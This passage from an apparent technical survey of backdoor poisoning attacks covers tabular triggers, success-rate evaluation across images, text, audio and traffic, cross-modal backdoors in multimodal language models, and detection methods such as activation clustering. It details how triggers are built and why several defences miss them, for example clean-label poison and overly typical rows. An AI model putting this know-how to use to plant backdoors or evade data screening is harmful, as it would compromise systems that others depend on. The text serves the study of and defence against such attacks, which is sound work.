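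With 0.5% of the rows poisoned, changing a single column to an out-of-bounds value gave an ASR near 100% in most cases. The in-bounds trigger needed up to 3% of the rows to reach a similar ASR. The worst case was SAINT, one of the transformers, on the astronomical data, where the ASR averaged only 90% at 3%.

The attack was harder because it used common values, not because it stayed in range. Pleiter and colleagues also tried setting the three columns to their minimum values, which are in range by definition. This brought the ASR to about 100% with at most 0.4% of the rows poisoned, again except for SAINT on the astronomical data. Maximum values were the next most effective. A model can learn to respond to one extreme value, but when each value appears in many clean rows, it has to learn the combination. In a table of 100,000 rows, the attacker would have to poison about 400 rows using minimum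 values and up to 3,000 using common ones.

One of the in-bounds successes may not be a backdoor. On the particle data, an unpoisoned model already assigned most rows with the trigger to the target class, because it associated the three trigger values with that class. An ASR near 100% on this dataset is therefore a poor measure of what the poisoning added.

Pleiter and colleagues also tried a clean-label version with a single out-of-bounds column. Its ASR exceeded 90% in most experiments, but the attack took about twice the poisoning rate on the loan and particle data. On the forest data, attacking one model took 121 altered rows instead of 37.

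Spectral Signatures, a defence that looks for training rows that cause unusual activity inside the neural network, clearly separated poisoned rows with out-of-bounds values from clean rows. With in-bounds values, the separation was less clear on the forest data, and the two groups overlapped on the particle data. The defence mostly failed when the attacker used the values most common in the target class rather than those most common across all rows. But such values also push an unpoisoned model towards the target class, so comparing the results with an unpoisoned model is even more important for this attack.

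Out-of-range triggers remain common in research on traffic. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) attacked models that receive labelled rows along with each question and need no training on them. Their trigger set several columns of flow records to ten standard deviations above the average. With 10 poisoned rows among 2,000, the attack success rate was 95.9% to 100% on two models and two datasets.

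Some columns can't hold a standardised value of 10. A yes/no column that is 1 in a tenth of the rows has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so a standardised 10 corresponds to a raw value of 3.1, but the column can only hold 0 or 1. Nassiri and colleagues call the trigger intentionally strong and out of distribution. Their result shows how readily these models learn a pattern from a few rows, but it doesn't show that any traffic could contain the pattern.

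### CatBack and columns of categories

Many tables also have columns of categories, such as occupation or marital status, whose values have no maximum and cannot be increased slightly. Software often stores such a column using one-hot encoding, which creates a yes/no column for each category and requires exactly one of them to be 1. A trigger that sets two of them to 1 produces an invalid row, such as one with two marital statuses.

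Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, avoid this by turning each category into a single number based on how often it occurs. If category $l$ occurs $c_l$ times and the most common one $c_{\max}$ times, its number is

$$r_l=\frac{c_{\max}-c_l}{c_{\max}-1}.$$

In their example, categories A, B, C and D occur 50, 50, 30 and 20 times. The categories become 0, 0, 0.408 and 0.612, and a small offset moves B to 0.01 so that it differs from A. The attacker can then treat every column as numeric and search for one set of additions, $\delta$, that works on all rows. Afterwards, the attacker clips each column to its range, rounds to the nearest number that stands for a category, and turns the numbers back into categories, so the victim receives an ordinary table.

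Suppose $\delta$ adds 0.3 to this column. A and B move to about 0.3, where the nearest category is C, so both become C. C moves to 0.708, which clipping reduces to 0.612, so it becomes D. D stays as it is. The effect of the same addition therefore depends on the row's original category, and every row that changes moves to a rarer category, regardless of what the categories mean.

To find $\delta$, the attacker trains a clean model and minimises

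$$-\log f_t(\hat x)+\beta\lVert \hat x-\text{mode}\rVert_1+\lambda\lVert \hat x-\text{mode}\rVert_2^2,$$

averaged over rows from other classes. Here $\hat x$ is the altered row and $f_t$ is the probability that the model gives the target class. The first term makes the target class likely, and the other two pull every column towards its most common value. Tajalli and colleagues say that this limits how many columns change. But the penalty is smallest when the altered row equals the mode, not when it equals the original row, so it can also reward changing columns that held uncommon values.

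They compared CatBack with Pleiter and colleagues' in-bounds trigger and with a version of BadNets that sets about 8% of the columns to random values within their ranges. With 2% of the rows poisoned, all three had an ASR of at least 93% on three of the five datasets. The other two, on census records and bank marketing, were harder:

| Dataset and model | In-bounds, most common values | Random values in range | CatBack |
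|---|---|---|---|
| Census, FT-Transformer | 15.2% | 86.8% | 99.6% |
| Census, SAINT | 17.5% | 87.8% | 93.4% |
| Census, TabNet | 2.0% | 53.0% | 97.1% |
| Census, XGBoost | 18.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Bank, FT-Transformer | 28.8% | 96.0% | 99.9% |
| Bank, SAINT | 78.1% | 95.9% | 100.0% |
| Bank, TabNet | 24.2% | 73.0% | 88.2% |
| Bank, XGBoost | 99.3% | 99.7% | 97.3% |

The middle column again suggests that the problem is common values, not the range. The census table has 12 columns, so 8% is about one column, yet one random value did far better than three common values. Most people in the census data have no capital gains or losses, so a trigger built from the most common values may look much like an ordinary row.

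In CatBack, the attacker chooses $\delta$ so that a clean model already predicts the target class, which makes CatBack partly an evasion attack. The results tables don't include the ASR for an unpoisoned model with the same trigger, so they don't show how much the poisoning contributed to the high success rates.

The attack works without control over training. Tajalli and colleagues built the trigger with one model and used it against XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, which they treated as unknown to the attacker. They also uploaded poisoned tables to Google's AutoML service, which trains a model automatically. The attack success rate there was between 97% and 100%, and the service gave no warnings.

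These attackers could see the whole training table. When attackers could see only a tenth of it, the ASR hardly changed on the three larger datasets but fell to between 52% and 83% on the bank data.

An isolation forest found none of the poisoned rows. It flagged exactly as many rows as had been poisoned, 520 in the census data and 9,296 in the forest data, but all of them were clean. Flagging that many at random would have caught about 10 and 186 poisoned rows. This suggests that CatBack's rows are more ordinary than real ones, which makes sense because the attacker pulls each column towards its most common value. A defender might do better to look for unusually typical rows, though Tajalli and colleagues didn't test this.

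### Ordinary values in an impossible row

The in-bounds trigger and CatBack both keep each column within its own limits, but neither ensures that the columns are consistent with one another. In a traffic table, for example, the most common number of connections in a row may well be one. If a trigger writes 1 into that column of the three-connection row, the row still has a minimum of 300 bytes and a maximum of 40,000, which is impossible because the two must be equal for a single connection.

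The benchmark tables have similar links between columns. The census data records both marital status and relationship, so CatBack could change "married" to "never married" and leave "husband" in the next column. The risk is greater in the forest data, where the 44 category columns form two one-hot groups, 4 columns for the wilderness area and 40 for the soil type. CatBack treats them as 44 separate categories, and its rounding step does not prevent a patch of forest from having two soil types or none.

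In the particle data, 7 of the 28 columns are calculated from the other 21, so changing only one of the seven makes the record inconsistent. In the credit card data, 28 of the 30 columns are mixtures of original fields that the publisher kept secret. An attacker with a real payment card cannot set any of these 28 columns directly.

The check that no clean row matches the in-bounds trigger has a drawback here. It keeps ordinary rows from setting off the backdoor, but three common values that never occur together may be absent because they can't. If each value appeared in a fifth of the rows independently, about 800 rows in every 100,000 would have all three. Finding none would be a reason to suspect a rule. (In columns with many decimal places, even the most common value can be rare, and then the absence means little.)

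Research on evasion attacks gives some idea of how often such contradictions arise. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021), up to 82% of the rows altered by a standard attack method broke rules learned from the data. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field, found that studies enforced relations between columns less often than any other constraint. It also cites a study in which up to 99% of the rows produced by generative models trained to imitate the data were infeasible. Neither figure is for backdoors, so neither applies directly to a trigger that someone chose in advance.

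*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds of rule. *Structure constraints* limit the values in a single column, for example by type and range, and *relation constraints* limit which values can appear together in different columns. The paper's example is a record of a web page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. Each percentage is possible on its own, but no page can have both because an empty link leads nowhere.

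They express relation constraints as *denial constraints*, which are lists of statements that can't all be true at once. One for the traffic table would be "the number of connections is 1, and the minimum differs from the maximum". Software can find many such rules by searching a dataset. In a test with phishing pages, altered records that obeyed the rules were easier to turn into real pages than records altered by earlier methods.

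Tajalli and colleagues acknowledge that their field has no accepted measure of how noticeable a trigger in a table is. They suggest measuring both how similar each column is to the original and how well the relations between columns are preserved. They leave the second part open because these relations differ between datasets and may take a specialist to identify.

Automatic rule-finding could help an auditor with this, but the choice of method matters if the table may already contain poison. Some methods keep only rules that every row obeys, so if a trigger breaks a rule in 2% of the rows, they drop the rule that would have exposed it. Ben-Tov and colleagues use methods that tolerate a small share of violations. These can keep the rule, and the auditor can then inspect the rows that break it.

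## Testing a claimed attack and comparing results across kinds of input

Many of the attacks described so far have success rates above 90%, but those rates aren't directly comparable. Some count only the inputs that had room for the trigger, some come from attackers who trained the model themselves, and some would be nearly as high without any poisoning. Five questions help to compare them, and their order matters because a bad answer to an early one can make the later figures irrelevant.

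1. What does the attacker control: the data, the training settings or the model itself?
2. Which level of validity did the researchers enforce, and at which step?
3. Did the triggered inputs go through the real pipeline, in both training and testing?
4. Was the trigger stronger in testing than in training?
5. How often does an unpoisoned model already give the target answer?

### From the attacker's powers to the test trigger

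Attacks described as "poisoning" differ in what the attacker controls. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), the attacker poisons training examples and also chooses the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. In an experiment on film reviews described below, continuing training after the model had stopped improving on held-out data raised an attack's success rate from at most 65% to as much as 85%. TrojanFlow's attacker has even more control and trains the classifier.

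The best evidence of validity is an object that someone could send, such as a saved image, recording, text or packet capture. An array of numbers that the researchers clipped halfway through the pipeline is weaker evidence.

Researchers sometimes switch off a processing step because it harms the trigger. In the master's thesis *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks* (TU Delft, 2021), Koffas reused an image classifier whose training procedure randomly shifted and rotated the pictures. This distorted the trigger a lot, so Koffas left the step out. The model's accuracy didn't suffer, but a victim who kept the step would have trained on different patterns. Such steps can also help an attacker who plans for them. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that random changes to the training pictures raised the success rate of an improved trigger.

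Ordinary preprocessing can remove a text trigger before it reaches the model. The text classifiers in Koffas's thesis first convert capitals to lower case, delete punctuation, keep only the 10,000 most common words and cut off each review after 250 words. These steps would erase a trigger made of capitals or punctuation, and would replace a rare word with a general marker for unknown words.

If the test trigger is stronger than the training trigger, as in some of the checkerboard tests, the paper should report both perturbation budgets. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* trained networks with a faint trigger whose amplitude was 16 brightness levels. Wherever this trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, testing with the full-strength trigger raised the success rate to essentially 100%.

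### What an unpoisoned model does with the same inputs

An attack success rate measures a backdoor only if an unpoisoned model would have answered differently on the same inputs. An unpoisoned model nearly always would when the trigger is a fixed patch on an image. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) tested triggers on clean models and reported success rates of about 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet. These rates are what random guessing would give on datasets with 10, 100 and 200 classes, so the triggers themselves probably had almost no effect.

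Optimised triggers can fool a classifier even without poisoning. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) altered each picture by at most 8 levels so that a separate network would favour the target class. A clean classifier already gave the target answer for 41 to 76% of these pictures, depending on which network the attacker had used. Poisoning 1% of the training data raised this to between 82 and 97%. The poisoning therefore added about 34 percentage points on average, and the rest of the success rate came from ordinary evasion.

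The problem can be worse in text. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, gave the same triggered texts to clean and poisoned models and took the difference in ASR, which they call ASRD:

$$\mathrm{ASRD}=\lvert \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{poisoned}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}}\rvert .$$

These are some of their results for BERT, a widely used language model:

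| Trigger and task | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words, film reviews | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 points |
| Sentence structure, offensive posts | 3.8% | 99.2% | 95.4 points |
| Sentence structure, film reviews | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 points |
| Biblical style, film reviews | 80.0% | 94.7% | 14.7 points |
| Poetic style, hate speech | 88.6% | 90.0% | 1.5 points |

Poisoning contributed almost nothing to the poetic style's high success rate in the third column. Rewriting a text as poetry fools the clean model nearly as often, so that column alone doesn't show that the backdoor works. The two rows for sentence structure show that the baseline depends on the task, so each dataset needs its own.

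Shen and colleagues give two reasons for the high baselines. Rewriting can produce text unlike anything in the training data, and it can change the meaning so that the answer counted as wrong is correct. Of the film reviews rewritten as poetry, they classed 21.1% as unlike the training data. The clean model's ASR was 79.5%, so the first reason can explain only about a quarter of it. They give examples of changed meaning but don't count how often it happens.

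ASRD has two weaknesses. The absolute value hides the sign, so a trigger that works less well after poisoning would still get a positive score. The difference also can't exceed the percentage of texts on which the trigger fails against the clean model. For the Biblical style, that was only 20.0%. Poisoning raised the success rate by 14.7 points, so the trigger worked on about 74% of those texts, assuming it still worked on every text where it had worked against the clean model. The same calculation gives 13% for poetry on hate speech. It is best to publish both success rates, so that readers can calculate the difference.

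### End-to-end success

Suppose an attacker prepares 1,000 triggered inputs from outside the target class. Of these, 900 are well-formed. In 720 of those 900, the trigger is still present after processing, and the model assigns 648 of the 720 to the target class.

The ASR on the survivors is 648/720, or 90%. The end-to-end success rate is 648/1,000, or 64.8%. The second figure is the product of the three steps:

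$$\frac{900}{1000}\times\frac{720}{900}\times\frac{648}{720}=0.9\times0.8\times0.9=0.648 .$$

A paper that excludes malformed inputs but counts lost triggers as failures would report 648/900, or 72%. All three figures are correct, and a paper could call any of them the attack success rate. Which one it reports can change which attack looks stronger. An attack that loses no inputs and succeeds on 75% of them looks weaker than this one if this one is reported at 90%, but it works more often in practice.

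Testers have to count surviving triggers by inspecting the input, without looking at the model's answer. For text, they can check whether the trigger words are still among the first 250. Compression weakens an image pattern gradually, so there is no clear point at which the trigger is lost, and it is better to omit this count and report only the end-to-end rate.

The 180 well-formed inputs that lost their trigger still reach the model, which may put a few of them in the target class by mistake. The example doesn't count these ordinary errors as successes. If testers can't tell which inputs kept their trigger, they can estimate the number of such errors from the rate at which the unpoisoned model puts the same inputs in the target class.

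Processing can also remove triggers from training data. If an attacker submits 1,000 poisoned examples to a dataset of 100,000 and only 720 keep their trigger, the poisoning rate falls from 1% at submission to about 0.7% in training. If an experiment adds poisoned examples after processing, the reported rate is the one in training, and a real attacker would have to submit more examples to reach it.

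The number of test inputs also matters, because chance alone can move a rate of 64.8% by about 3 points either way with 1,000 inputs and by about 13 points with 50.

### Why the budgets have no common scale

Researchers limit the size of a trigger in units that suit the input, but those units can't be converted into one another. A pixel budget usually limits the largest change to any pixel value, while a signal-to-noise ratio is the logarithm of a ratio of average powers. A token count doesn't show which tokens the attacker chose, and byte overhead doesn't show where the attacker added the bytes.

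Converting trigger sizes to percentages doesn't make them comparable across kinds of input. A trigger of 10 brightness levels is about 4% of the range, a sound 20 dB below the speech has 1% of its power, five words are 2% of a 250-word review, and TrojanFlow adds 0.02% to the traffic. By percentage, the brightness change is the largest and the five words come second. But a reader would notice five unrelated words at once, while a change of 10 brightness levels is hard to see.

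Even for two image triggers, which one is stronger can depend on how the change is measured. Gu and colleagues' single bright pixel changes one pixel of a 784-pixel image by as much as 255 levels, while a checkerboard changes every pixel by 10. The single pixel is about 25 times as strong when measured by the largest change to any pixel, but slightly weaker when measured by the root-mean-square change, which is $255/\sqrt{784}\approx9.1$ for the single pixel and 10 for the checkerboard.

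*BackdoorMBTI* (2024), a benchmark that covers images, text and audio, had the same difficulty when it added noise to its test data. It used a character error rate of 0.1 for text, and added random noise with a variance of 1 to a quarter of the images and recordings. There is no reason to think these are equally severe. Noise with a variance of 1 is invisible if pixel values run from 0 to 255, but obscures the picture if they run from 0 to 1. For text, *BITE* (2022) uses several criteria rather than a single number. It evaluates poisoned examples by how natural they read, how suspicious they look among clean ones, how much of the meaning they keep and whether the label still fits.

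A more ambitious attempt comes from Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They study evasion, not poisoning, but their measure would apply to triggers as well. If $x$ is the original input, $\hat x$ the altered one and $x^{nn}$ the nearest real example that the model correctly assigns to the target class, the "aggressiveness" of the change is

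$$\frac{D(x,\hat x)}{D(x,x^{nn})},$$

where $D$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the inputs' features. A value of 1 means that the attacker moved the input as far as the nearest genuine member of the target class.

This removes the units, but the results are still hard to compare. Valid attacks averaged 0.80 and 0.84 on two text datasets, 0.09 to 0.54 on botnet traffic and 42.26 on Windows malware. The malware figure has a standard deviation of zero, while another attack in the same table has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 629, which is practically impossible for a ratio that can't be negative. The two deviations were probably swapped. If so, a few extreme files account for most of the 42.26. The ratio also measures distance in the model's representation, so it can't show whether a person would notice the change.

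The kinds of input differ in more than their units:

| Input | Main rules | Projection | Usual budget | Usual point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Whole numbers from 0 to 255, each independent of the others | Round and clip each value | Brightness levels, or the area of a patch | Compression; for real objects, angle, distance and light |
| Audio | A limited range for each sample; no frequency above half the sampling rate | Clip the peaks or turn the volume down; filter out high frequencies | Signal-to-noise ratio, or duration | Resampling, voice detection, playback in a room |
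| Text | One token from a fixed list at each position | Choose the nearest token, which may not suit the sentence | Words or tokens changed | Tokenisation, length limits, readers |
| Network traffic | Packets: whole bytes, size limits, working protocols. Records: totals and other fields must agree | Packets: round, never shrink, cap the size. Records: satisfy all the rules together | Added bytes, packets or delay | Devices that rewrite packets; records that no traffic could produce |

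### Figures that do compare

Four results mean roughly the same thing for every kind of input. The first is the end-to-end success rate at a stated poisoning rate, reported with the number of poisoned examples and the attack's success rate on an unpoisoned model.

Lost clean accuracy is a drawback for the attacker that can also be compared across kinds of input, though clean accuracy is useless as a test for backdoors. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) poisoned several kinds of classifier and got attack success rates of 96.7 to 100%. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy never changed by more than 1.15 percentage points. On pictures of clothing, the largest loss was 3.3 points, for a simple linear classifier with 20% of its data poisoned.

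False activation rates can also be compared across kinds of input, provided that the test includes both ordinary inputs and near misses, such as a similar phrase or another pair of glasses. In their face-recognition study, Chen and colleagues accepted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, but they dropped this condition when they counted activations by a wrong trigger, so both measurements were strict. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a service that handles a million inputs a day would have a thousand false activations daily, and someone would probably investigate.

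The last figure that can be compared across kinds of input is the share of poisoned examples that a detector catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 1%. The defender sets the threshold on clean data, then counts how many poisoned examples the detector flags. The false-alarm rate has to be fixed because a detector can reach any catch rate by flagging more examples.

The tasks still differ in difficulty. For example, a random guess is right half the time with two classes and a tenth of the time with ten. *SoK* (2023), a systematic study of image triggers, reports that backdoors are easier to plant in a network trained from scratch than in one adapted from an existing model, and recommends testing both.

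### The same experiments on images, text and audio

Koffas's thesis comes closest to a controlled comparison, since it varied the trigger's size, position and type in much the same way for three kinds of input. It trained three networks for each kind, repeated every run three times, and gave the attacker control of the data only:

| | Images | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Ten kinds of object | Positive or negative film review | Four spoken words |
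| Trigger | Random pixels in a square, a line or scattered | One to five unrelated words, together or scattered | A 21 kHz tone, whole or in pieces |
| Share of the input covered | 6 to 28% of the pixels | 0.4 to 2% of the words | 15 to 60% of the recording |
| Largest poisoning rate | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

(Koffas first raised the recordings' sampling rate so that they could hold the tone.)

Larger triggers usually worked better when few training examples were poisoned. With ten poisoned images and a square trigger in the middle, the attack's success rate on one network rose from 26.5% for 8 by 8 pixels to 89.9% for 17 by 17. With 50 or more poisoned images, every size worked well. With 75 poisoned reviews, the success rate was 31.2% for one trigger word in the middle and 74.6% for five. In audio, the duration of the trigger tone made much less difference. Koffas attributes this to the audio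 networks' input features, which keep little information about time.

The effect of size also depends on the network. The text classifier that gave the figures above turns each word into a vector and averages the vectors over all 250 positions. If $k$ trigger words with average vector $u$ replace words with average vector $r$, the result shifts by

$$\frac{k}{250}\,(u-r).$$

The shift grows in proportion to $k$, which fits the nearly straight line that Koffas found. The formula doesn't include position, so position can't affect this classifier's output. A second text network uses only the strongest short phrase, and the number of trigger words hardly mattered there.

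The trigger's position mattered most in text, where triggers at the end of a review did worst on all three networks, mainly because the 250-word limit cut some of them off. In images, the middle was the worst place for the smallest square (61.2%, against about 64% in two corners) and the best for the largest (94.7%, against 87%). These figures are averages over different amounts of training and poison. In audio, the three positions differed by only about two points.

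Shape also made a difference. A line of 64 pixels in the middle averaged 76.1%, while a square of the same area averaged 61.2%. Koffas explains that the network's first layer slides small filters over the picture, and a long, thin shape touches more filter positions. Koffas counts 136 positions for the line and 100 for the square. The line's count should be 128, because the picture is only 32 pixels wide and the line already spans it, but the difference still supports the explanation.

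On average, text was the hardest of the three kinds of input to attack with the networks that Koffas compared. This doesn't show that text is safer, because the text trigger covered a far smaller part of the input than the other triggers did, the poisoning rates differed, and the result changed considerably with another text network.

Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) later extended the work to clean-label attacks, in which poisoned samples keep their correct labels, in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*. With mislabelled samples, the attack reached 100% success on two image datasets using 300 poisoned pictures, or 0.6% of the data. The clean-label attack was much less effective on pictures of clothing than on colour photographs, needed far more poisoned data for news articles than for film reviews, and failed on speech. Koffas and colleagues suggest that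 news articles are harder to attack than film reviews because so many of their words reveal the topic.

This study used a 7 kHz tone, which fits in ordinary 16 kHz recordings, so its audio results are better evidence about unmodified data. Its results also complicate the finding on position. The end of a review became the best place for the trigger with pretrained word vectors, and one of the two speech networks also responded best to a tone at the end of the recording.

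A high poisoning rate can make up for a small trigger, and vice versa, so which factor matters most depends on the range each study tested. This is why two studies with several authors in common seem to disagree, with Koffas and colleagues naming the poisoning rate and *SoK* naming the trigger's size. *SoK* also found that the poisoning rate hardly mattered for large triggers but could matter enormously for small ones, and Koffas's thesis found that size hardly mattered once there was enough poison.

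### Triggers that move between training and use

An attacker who plays a sound in a room or adds packets to live traffic often can't choose where the trigger appears in the input. Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022), in *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, asked whether global average pooling, a common network layer, solves this problem for the attacker. The layer replaces a map of features with its average over all positions, as in the text classifier above. A network that keeps only the average should respond to a trigger anywhere, without extra poisoned training data.

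Each network was trained ten times with the layer and ten times without it, and triggers were tested at the beginning, middle and end of the input, or in the corners and centre of a picture. In a large speech network, the layer had the intended effect of making the backdoor work with the trigger in any position, rather than only in its training position. In a small speech network with 30 words to recognise, the layer stopped the attack altogether, even when the trigger was in its training position.

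In text, two networks with the averaging layer responded almost equally to the trigger at every position, but the success rate was at most 65% until longer training raised it to 85%. Averaging explains both the equal response and the low success rate, because it discards the positions of the five trigger words and dilutes them among 250 words.

Image networks trained with 100 poisoned pictures still needed the trigger in the same place. The success rate was at least 90% there. When the trigger had moved, the layer raised the rate to only 33% in three of the cases. Adding more poisoned pictures didn't help much. The researchers conclude that backdoors that work wherever the trigger appears are possible but rare, because the network must be large enough to learn the trigger and must also discard its position. A claim that a trigger works anywhere therefore needs tests with the trigger in different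 positions, on each network the claim covers.

### Planting through one kind of input and activating through another

Some models accept several kinds of input, so an attacker might plant a backdoor with pictures and trigger it with sound. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the attacker trains and publishes a connector, the small component that passes pictures, sounds or text from an encoder to a language model. This requires much more control than poisoning data alone. The attacker teaches the connector to link one example and 49 variants of it to a fixed sentence, then adjusts each new input until the connector's output is close to its output for the poisoned examples.

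In the PandaGPT model, pictures triggered a backdoor planted through audio 74.5% of the time and one planted through text 92.5% of the time. In NExT-GPT, the rates were 96% for the audio backdoor and 99% for the text one. The researchers changed actual pixels by up to 32 levels and saved the resulting pictures.

Their other results don't meet the same standard. They altered audio features rather than a recording, and they altered text by shifting its vectors, which they acknowledge needn't correspond to any words. Backdoors planted with pictures and activated through these altered features or vectors succeeded more than 99% of the time. This shows that the model has a weakness shared across input types, but it doesn't show that a real sound or sentence could exploit it.

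Success rates are also high without poisoning. When Wang and colleagues optimised inputs directly against a clean connector, they got the target sentence in 81.5% of cases with pictures, 98.5% with audio features and 99.2% with text vectors. With a connector poisoned through pictures, the rates were 99.5%, 99.2% and 99.4%, so poisoning added 18 points for pictures and less than one for the other two. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the direct attack assumes more feedback from the model under attack. The poisoning attack also mixes backdoor and evasion, because it has no fixed trigger and every input gets its own change. Still, a tester who examines only one kind of input could miss a backdoor that another kind can reach.

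### Whether results on invalid inputs carry over

Researchers often work with invalid inputs because valid ones take longer to produce. Dyrmishi and colleagues needed 0.002 seconds to alter a list of malware features and 45 seconds to produce a working malware file. They tested whether training a model on the quickly made examples can help it resist the realistic ones. Their study concerns evasion of unpoisoned models, so it applies to backdoors only by analogy, but it directly tests whether results from invalid inputs hold for valid ones.

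They hardened each model by training it on altered inputs with the correct labels, and then attacked it with valid inputs. The table shows the share of those inputs that the model still classified correctly:

| Task | No hardening | Hardened on invalid inputs | Hardened on valid inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Neris botnet traffic | 0% | 100% | 100% |
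| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

The invalid texts contained misspellings such as "pKorly", while the valid ones used synonyms. The invalid traffic records all broke known rules, yet they protected the botnet detector completely. For malware, even altered features that obeyed all the listed rules didn't help, because obeying them doesn't guarantee that a working file with those features exists. Using four times as many invalid examples made no difference for text or malware.

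Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the pattern by the direction of the changes. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity between valid and invalid changes was 0.88 on the Neris botnet traffic and 0.39 on malware. On the botnet traffic, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. But a shared direction doesn't seem to be enough, because the similarity was also about 0.9 for text, where the protection was only partial and synonyms produced a wider spread of examples than misspellings did.

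When a paper writes its backdoor trigger straight into the features, a reader can ask the researchers to build some real triggered objects, compute the change in features $\varphi(T(z))-\varphi(z)$ for each, and compare these changes with the trigger they used. If the real changes affect the same features in the same direction and by similar amounts, the result has a fair chance of holding for real objects. If the real objects also change many other features, or can't reach the intended values, the attack needs a new test with the valid trigger in both the training data and the test inputs.

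## Screening training data and incoming inputs

A defender can look for poison in the training data before it does harm, and for triggers in the inputs that arrive later. The cheapest checks need only the rules of the data format. The most expensive need a trained model and many extra predictions, so it makes sense to run them in this order:

| Check | Triggers it can catch | Valid triggers that pass by design |
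|---|---|---|
| Format and range | Values outside a column's legal limits | Anything made of legal values, such as a bright pixel or a polite sentence |
| Combinations of fields | Totals that don't add up | Edits that keep the fields consistent; rows computed from real traffic |
| Outlier tests | Extreme values, rare strings | Common values, fluent phrases |
| Internal activations | Mislabelled examples that the network recognises by their trigger | Poison too rare to form a group, or designed to resemble the target class inside the network |
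| Incoming inputs | Triggers that overrule everything else in the input | Triggers that work only on some classes, or that the test itself damages |

### Checks that need no model

The rules of a format have no exceptions, so a check based on them raises no false alarms. A percentage of 110 is either an error or an attack, and the defender can reject the row in both cases. But an attacker who knows the format will obey it, so these checks mostly narrow the choice of triggers. A service that accepts only 16 kHz recordings, for example, can't receive a 21 kHz tone. (Recompressing pictures as JPEG or cutting non-speech from recordings can also destroy a trigger, but without identifying it.)

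A range learned from the data is less reliable than one taken from the format's documentation. If the defender uses the largest value in a poisoned table as the limit, an out-of-bounds trigger passes the check. A limit taken from older, trusted data rejects the trigger, but it also rejects legitimate new values larger than any in that data.

Checks on combinations of fields, such as the denial constraints that Ben-Tov and colleagues use, catch some triggers made of ordinary values. They can't catch Severi and colleagues' poison when the attacker copies real connections, because the rows then describe traffic that took place. The time-to-live trigger also passes these checks, since no rule requires all packets in a flow to arrive with the same value. Pixels and sound samples have no such rules, so the checks don't help with ordinary pictures and recordings.

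Outlier tests look for examples that lie far from the others. They fail when triggers use common values, and an isolation forest missed every CatBack row for this reason. They can also fail because raw values are the wrong thing to compare. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) split each class of handwritten digits into two groups by pixel values, hoping that one group would hold the poison. With 10% of each class poisoned, the split put only 58.6% of the pictures in the right group, whereas flagging nothing would have been correct for 90% of them. With 33% poisoned, the figure rose to 90.8%, probably because there was then enough poison to determine the split.

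### Clustering a network's activations

The same researchers did far better by comparing the numbers inside the network. A backdoored network may put a stop sign with a sticker in the same class as a real speed-limit sign, but for different reasons, so its internal values, called activations, should differ. Activation clustering looks for this difference:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
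2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Separate the examples by class.
4. Compress each example's activations to ten numbers.
5. Split each class into two clusters with *k-means*, which assigns each example to the cluster with the nearest average.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is needed because k-means produces two clusters even in a clean class. One option is to compare the clusters' sizes. Clean classes often divided fairly evenly, while a poisoned class divided into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. But some clean classes split 70/30, and a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 71/29, so size alone can't separate these cases.

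A slower test worked better. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify the excluded examples. Let $l$ be the number of examples the network assigns to their original class and $p$ the number it assigns to the most common other class. A ratio $l/p$ below 1 suggests poison. For one class of digits, the ratio was 0.01 with poison and 15.18 without.

In 2018, the clustering was 99.97% accurate on digits with 10% poison, and 100% accurate on traffic signs and film reviews. It also helped Chen, Carvalho and colleagues identify the trigger. In the film reviews, the smaller cluster held 479 texts, and a summary of its main topics included the invented signature that served as the trigger.

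These attacks all used false labels and poisoned at least a tenth of a class, though. K-means looks for the split that most reduces the squared distances within the clusters. If a share $p$ of the examples has an average at distance $d$ from the average of the rest, separating them reduces the mean squared distance by

$$p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

K-means splits a class so as to reduce the mean squared distance from each picture to the centre of its cluster. Separating the poisoned pictures from the clean ones reduces it by $p(1-p)d^2$, where $p$ is the poisoned fraction and $d$ is the distance between the two groups' means. This is $0.09d^2$ for 10% poison, but only about $0.004d^2$ for the *Checkerboard* attack, whose 20 altered pictures were 0.4% of their class. Those pictures would have to lie almost five times as far from the clean ones to affect the split as much. If they are closer than that,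 k-means will probably divide the class by some natural difference and leave the poisoned pictures mixed with clean ones.

Clean-label poison also defeats the retraining test. Its labels are correct, so the new network should give these pictures the same labels, which makes the ratio high and the cluster look legitimate. Another method may still detect such poison from its activations, as the outlier defence did when it removed most of Dao and colleagues' altered faces.

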